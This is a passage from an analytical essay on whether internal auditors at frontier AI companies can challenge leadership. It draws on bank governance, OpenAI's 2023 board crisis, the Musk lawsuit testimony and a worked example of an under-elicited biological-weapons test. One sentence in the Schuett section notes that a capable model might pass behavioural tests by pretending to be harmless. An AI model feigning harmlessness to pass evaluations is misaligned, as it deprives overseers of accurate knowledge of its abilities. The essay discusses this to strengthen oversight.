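The case for separation rests mostly on reasoning and on histories such as Equitable Life's. No study here compares firms that let people check their own work with similar firms that did not. This gap is less worrying than it sounds, because the self-review threat is easy to understand and separation costs a large company little.

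Aebi and colleagues found some statistical support for giving risk officers direct access to the board, but the result rests on very few banks. Norman and colleagues found that such access can make auditors more cautious about giving bad news. Both results could be right, since a risk officer with a strong position may use the access well, while an auditor who fears for her career may use it to reassure the board.

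The evidence for expertise is somewhat better. Stulz and colleagues found the clearest benefits from voluntary committees whose members understood risk. But Aebi and colleagues found that banks whose directors had more financial experience did no better in the crisis, and sometimes did worse, which suggests that experience in taking risks is different from skill in controlling them.

Protection from dismissal is the hardest safeguard to judge. Its successes are almost invisible, because a chief executive who expects the board to refuse a dismissal will probably never propose one. CRD VI may soon make a proper test possible, because EU countries have adopted it at different times. Researchers could compare how often heads of internal audit leave within a year of a critical report, before and after the new rule, in countries that adopted it early and late. They would need supervisors' confidential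 records, and they would have to count resignations as well as dismissals, because banks might respond to the rule by paying heads of audit to resign.

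## Whether internal auditors at an AI company can challenge its leadership

An internal auditor can credibly challenge a company's leaders only if four conditions hold. She must be able to detect a problem, have access to a body with power over the executives, and be able to report the problem without serious harm to her career. That body must then act. If each condition held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 41% of the time. In practice the conditions affect one another, because an auditor who expects to be ignored has little reason to risk her career.

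### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett argues that developers of the most advanced models need an internal audit function, partly because their own evaluations can mislead them. A company may never test for a dangerous ability, or its laboratory results may not carry over to real use. The people who test a model during training are often the people building it, who want to release it. Tests of behaviour also don't reveal why a model behaved as it did, so a sufficiently capable model might pass them by pretending to be harmless. An auditor could sit in on discussions of test results and challenge convenient interpretations.

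Schuett also expects internal auditors to give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and to give worried employees someone to turn to outside the management chain. An engineer who thought a model was dangerous could tell the auditor without revealing secrets outside the company.

He concedes three limits. First, internal audit can slow releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks an auditor would plausibly have found flaws that delayed the release by further weeks or months. Second, senior managers can capture the audit function by informal means. Third, its value depends on having able and willing people, and few people know both auditing and AI.

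Despite these three problems, he still thinks companies should have internal audit, which he calls an "obvious first step" that might not be sufficient. Friction is the least serious of the three, because internal audit is meant to cause some delay. Capture and weak staff are worse, because they can leave a company with an audit department that looks sound but finds no problems. His argument also rests mainly on experience in other industries, and he calls for studies of how well internal audit works at AI developers once one of them has set it up.

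### Detecting the problem in time

Some of the most important failures are breaches of procedure, which a generalist auditor can find even if she can't keep up with researchers who release a major model every few months.

In 2026 Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. *Under Threat of Perjury...* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she said the chief executive, Sam Altman, had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip review by an internal safety board. An auditor could check such a claim by asking the lawyers.

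Auditors will find it hard to detect a test that follows the procedure but is too weak. Schuett points out that they have no established methods for advanced AI, and that any they develop may soon be out of date. AI agents can help by reading every test log instead of a sample, but if the agent runs on the developer's own model, the auditor is relying on the product she is checking. For now, auditors will probably be better at finding broken rules than bad judgement.

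### Reaching someone with power over the founder

Reporting to the supervisory board helps an auditor challenge the chief executive only if the board has power over the chief executive. A founder who controls most of the votes can usually replace directors who side with the auditor. The auditor's influence then depends on the goodwill of the person she may have to criticise, even if that founder wants to hear bad news. Some founders do, and they may argue that founders have good reason to, because they have more at stake than hired managers and take a longer view.

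The auditor would do better to send her report to a body that the founder cannot dismiss alone, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, provided it can also delay a release or order more tests. She also has to know who makes the decision. Stelling and colleagues found that developers' frameworks often leave unclear who has the final say or a veto. Where that is unclear, she might spend days persuading a committee that turns out to be only advisory.

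### Shares, loyalty and the cost of speaking up

AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares. An auditor with $4 million in shares would lose $200,000 if her report delayed a release and lowered the share price by 5%.

Shares also give employees a reason to prevent disasters, but it may be a weak one. If the release has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that makes her shares worthless, silence costs her $40,000 on average, a fifth of the cost of reporting. Once the shares are worthless, she can lose no more on them, however large the victims' losses are. Few people would do this calculation consciously, but they might still find reasons to think that a problem was minor.

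The company can largely solve this by paying assurance staff in cash and matching what researchers earn in salary and shares combined. A researcher who moves into audit should sell her shares first, to the company if there is no market for them. A leading developer could afford this without difficulty, though a start-up might struggle to.

The auditor will still depend for information on colleagues who own shares. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people were more willing to act dishonestly as a group when they shared the reward. It suggests that a release, or a rise in the company's value, could be such a reward. Private interviews and anonymous reporting would help, but a tester who expects to make a lot of money from the next share sale may not volunteer that her test was weak.

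Former employees may also keep quiet for fear of losing their shares. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it dropped the threat.

Many employees also believe in their company's mission. This can make them more willing to object when they think the company is failing to make AI safe, but it can also make them more lenient. An auditor who believes that her company is more careful than its rivals may conclude that a delay would help a less careful company and make the world more dangerous. She could be right, but almost every developer can make that argument, and it would excuse almost any breach. The board may weigh competition when it decides about a release, but the auditor should not consider it when she judges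 whether a test was adequate.

Several safety researchers have left OpenAI in public disagreement with it. Jan Leike, who co-led its work on controlling much more capable future models, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", according to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). According to Huo's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information.

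Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right about the dismissals. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the researchers also claim that safety workers will now be afraid to raise concerns. That could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds, because colleagues see the dismissals but not the evidence. However, these cases are weak evidence of how often staff raise concerns successfully, since those who succeed rarely resign or appear in the news. None of the four was an internal auditor. Bank-style protection from dismissal covers only the heads of control functions, so it would not have protected the three researchers.

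### OpenAI's board in November 2023

A board can dismiss a chief executive and still fail to keep him out, as happened at OpenAI in 2023. The board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he returned after five days with a reconstituted board, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report.

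Witnesses in Musk's lawsuit described how the board reached its decision. Helen Toner, a director at the time, cited a "pattern of behavior" related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director, confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors, according to RTÉ.

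The directors therefore depended on a senior executive who was building a case against his own chief executive. An internal auditor with access to the board might have reported problems as they arose, and the board could have responded with smaller measures, such as ordering a review the company had skipped. Instead, in November 2023 the board went straight to dismissing the chief executive, the one measure that nearly the whole workforce was prepared to fight. Employees would be much less likely to threaten mass resignation if the board delayed a release by a month.

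Sutskever soon changed sides and signed a letter supporting Altman's return. He testified that he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. In May 2026 he estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). His case shows that a person with a large financial stake in a company can still challenge its leader. We can't tell from it whether money, loyalty or concern for the mission mattered most when he changed his mind.

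The crisis is weak evidence about internal audit for other reasons too. The dispute was about a leader's general honesty, not a particular finding about a model. ABC7 News reports that Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board". The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but the verdict does not settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman, because Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins. The employees may also have had good reason to distrust a board that explained so little. Schuett, too, finds it hard to say what, if anything, internal audit would have changed.

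### A weak test ten days before release

Suppose a large AI company that has signed the Code plans to release a model in ten days. Its Framework requires testers to try as hard as a skilled attacker to draw out dangerous abilities, and to give the model 50 attempts at each task. The head of internal audit reads the logs of the biological-weapons test and finds that the team allowed only one attempt per task and that the model scored just below the danger threshold.

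The difference could easily matter. If the model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it will usually fail a single attempt, and the task will look too hard for it. Over 50 attempts, it has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, and one success is enough for an attacker who can recognise a good answer.

The head of research says a full repeat would take four weeks, about a quarter of the usual time between major releases. The chief executive wants to proceed.

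Her finding matters under the Code because signatories must draw out a model's abilities with methods that are at least state of the art and at least match what likely attackers could do. When they decide whether the risk is acceptable, their safety margin allows for the possibility that a test understated the model's abilities. The chief executive replies that the company set its threshold low for this reason. He may be right, but the Code does not require anyone outside executive management to agree with him before the release.

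The breach probably also gives the company reason to carry out a new Framework assessment, but the release does not have to wait for it. The chief executive promises to mention the finding at the supervisory board's next meeting, in five weeks, and the Code gives the auditor no express right to go to the directors sooner. If she insists, the chief executive can dismiss her, unless national law or the company's own rules prevent it. If she telephones the chair anyway and he believes her, the Code does not require him to answer her or delay the model's release, which goes ahead on the planned date.

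The AI Office might notice later. The company must send it a Model Report by launch, describing how the testers drew out the model's abilities. However, the Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lets the company send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The interim report sent in the meantime explains why the company considers the risk acceptable and how it decided to proceed, but need not describe the tests in detail. Officials might therefore first read about the single attempts three weeks after the release.

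With the safeguards that banks have, the auditor finds the problem in much the same way, although a right to unrestricted access makes it harder for the research team to withhold the logs. She goes to the chair of the supervisory board the same day, without asking the chief executive. Her report sets out the risk and recommends that the team spend a week repeating the tasks the model nearly solved. After reading it, the chief risk officer objects to the release in writing, so the decision moves to a higher level. The chief executive cannot dismiss the auditor or the chief risk officer without the supervisory board's approval. The chair calls a meeting for the fourth day, and the directors hear from the auditor before the launch.

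The safeguards therefore change whether she can reach the board and how much she risks by doing so. They do little to help her detect problems, and they do not make the directors cautious. The board may still approve the launch, perhaps because most directors think the model is probably safe. Schizer, a governance expert who testified for Musk in his lawsuit, rejected that kind of reasoning. According to the Californian news site Piedmont Exedra, he said that if Altman had released a model without a safety review, as Musk's lawyer alleged, the board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe. That rule is sensible because a company that skips a test without harm will be tempted to skip the next one.

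The company could make the board's response more reliable by deciding in advance how to respond to a breach. Homewood and colleagues compare three possible responses to a failed compliance review: delay nothing, delay certain actions until the company complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in all areas. They suggest the second for the most comprehensive kind of review. A company could write a similar rule into its Framework, committing not to release any model until it has properly repeated any inadequate dangerous-capability test.

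Because signatories also commit to implementing their Frameworks, the chief executive would then have to break the rule, or change it and explain the change to the AI Office. He could still argue that one attempt counted as a proper test, so the rule should specify the number of attempts. The auditor would then only have to show that the team had made one attempt instead of 50, not persuade directors that the model was dangerous.

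### The danger of false comfort

Internal assurance could make a board less careful. Directors who receive a reassuring report every quarter may stop asking questions, and a company can advertise its audit department while ignoring what the auditors find. Schuett mentions a long-standing concern that an organisation gains more legitimacy from being seen to have an external audit than from what the audit achieves. He thinks the same could be true of internal audit.

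Without an internal auditor, directors would still receive reassuring reports, but from executives, who are the least independent source. The better response is to keep internal assurance and limit what the auditor's opinion can be taken to mean. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors state the assumptions behind their conclusions, and that a conclusion lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. An internal auditor could do the same. For example, if she approved a test of a model that had no internet access, her approval would end when the company gave the model a web browser.

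This helps directors who read the report much more than it helps the public, who may hear only that the company "has independent internal audit". A company that uses its internal audit as public evidence of safety should therefore publish what the auditors examined and what they could not see.

### Internal or external auditors

Brundage and colleagues make a strong case for outside auditors. Commercial pressure can lead a company's own safety teams to narrow a test or approve it too early, and close-knit teams can persuade themselves to dismiss their doubts. Outside auditors do not share the team's loyalties and can compare several companies. Homewood and colleagues add that employees may tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers.

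External auditors also have reasons to be lenient, because they want to keep large clients and a small firm may depend on one client for much of its income. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and observe waiting periods when they move to or from the industry. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

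Few firms have all the necessary skills. Homewood and colleagues rate the four largest accounting firms high on experience of compliance reviews and low on knowledge of AI. They rate organisations that evaluate models, such as METR, the other way round. Among other options, they suggest hiring one of each type.

Outside auditors also depend heavily on what companies tell them. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and describe the lowest as the best of current practice. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. Outside reviews may also come too late. In the worked case, an annual review would probably have taken place after the launch.

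Brundage and colleagues say that outside review complements internal safety practices and regulation. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company first review its own compliance, so that it can fix problems before the outside review begins. A large developer can afford both internal and outside review, and the outside auditor should also examine whether the internal auditor is free to report.

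If a company had to choose between an internal and an outside auditor, the choice should depend on its board. Directors who want to act but know too little would gain most from an internal auditor, who can warn them before a release. If the directors will do whatever the founder wants, an outside auditor with the right to publish is more useful, because investors, customers and officials can then respond even if the board does not.

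### Bank rules without a bank supervisor

The last objection is that a bank's auditor has influence only because a supervisor backs her, so the same safeguards at an AI company might be just promises that the chief executive can withdraw. This is the hardest objection to answer, especially since formal safeguards have a mixed record even in supervised banks.

Some safeguards can work without a supervisor. The auditor's contract can require the board to approve any dismissal, and the company to give her several years' pay if it removes her without that approval. A court could then enforce at least the payment. The company can also require the consent of a body outside the founder's control before anyone changes these terms. But these rules are voluntary, and the companies that most need them are probably the least likely to adopt them. Schuett accepts this point and argues that society should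 not rely on voluntary adoption.

Pressure can also come from sources other than a traditional supervisor. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require outside audits of the advanced AI they buy and to clarify the rules on insurance for AI risks. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that would use government-approved standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would oversee outside auditors, but those auditors could check a company's internal assurance as part of their work.

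The EU's AI Office could already do part of a supervisor's job by asking how the board responded to the auditor's latest report and why any recent auditor left. A chief executive who expected those questions after every major release would have more reason to let the auditor speak to the board, but would expect them only if the Office seemed to have enough staff to ask.
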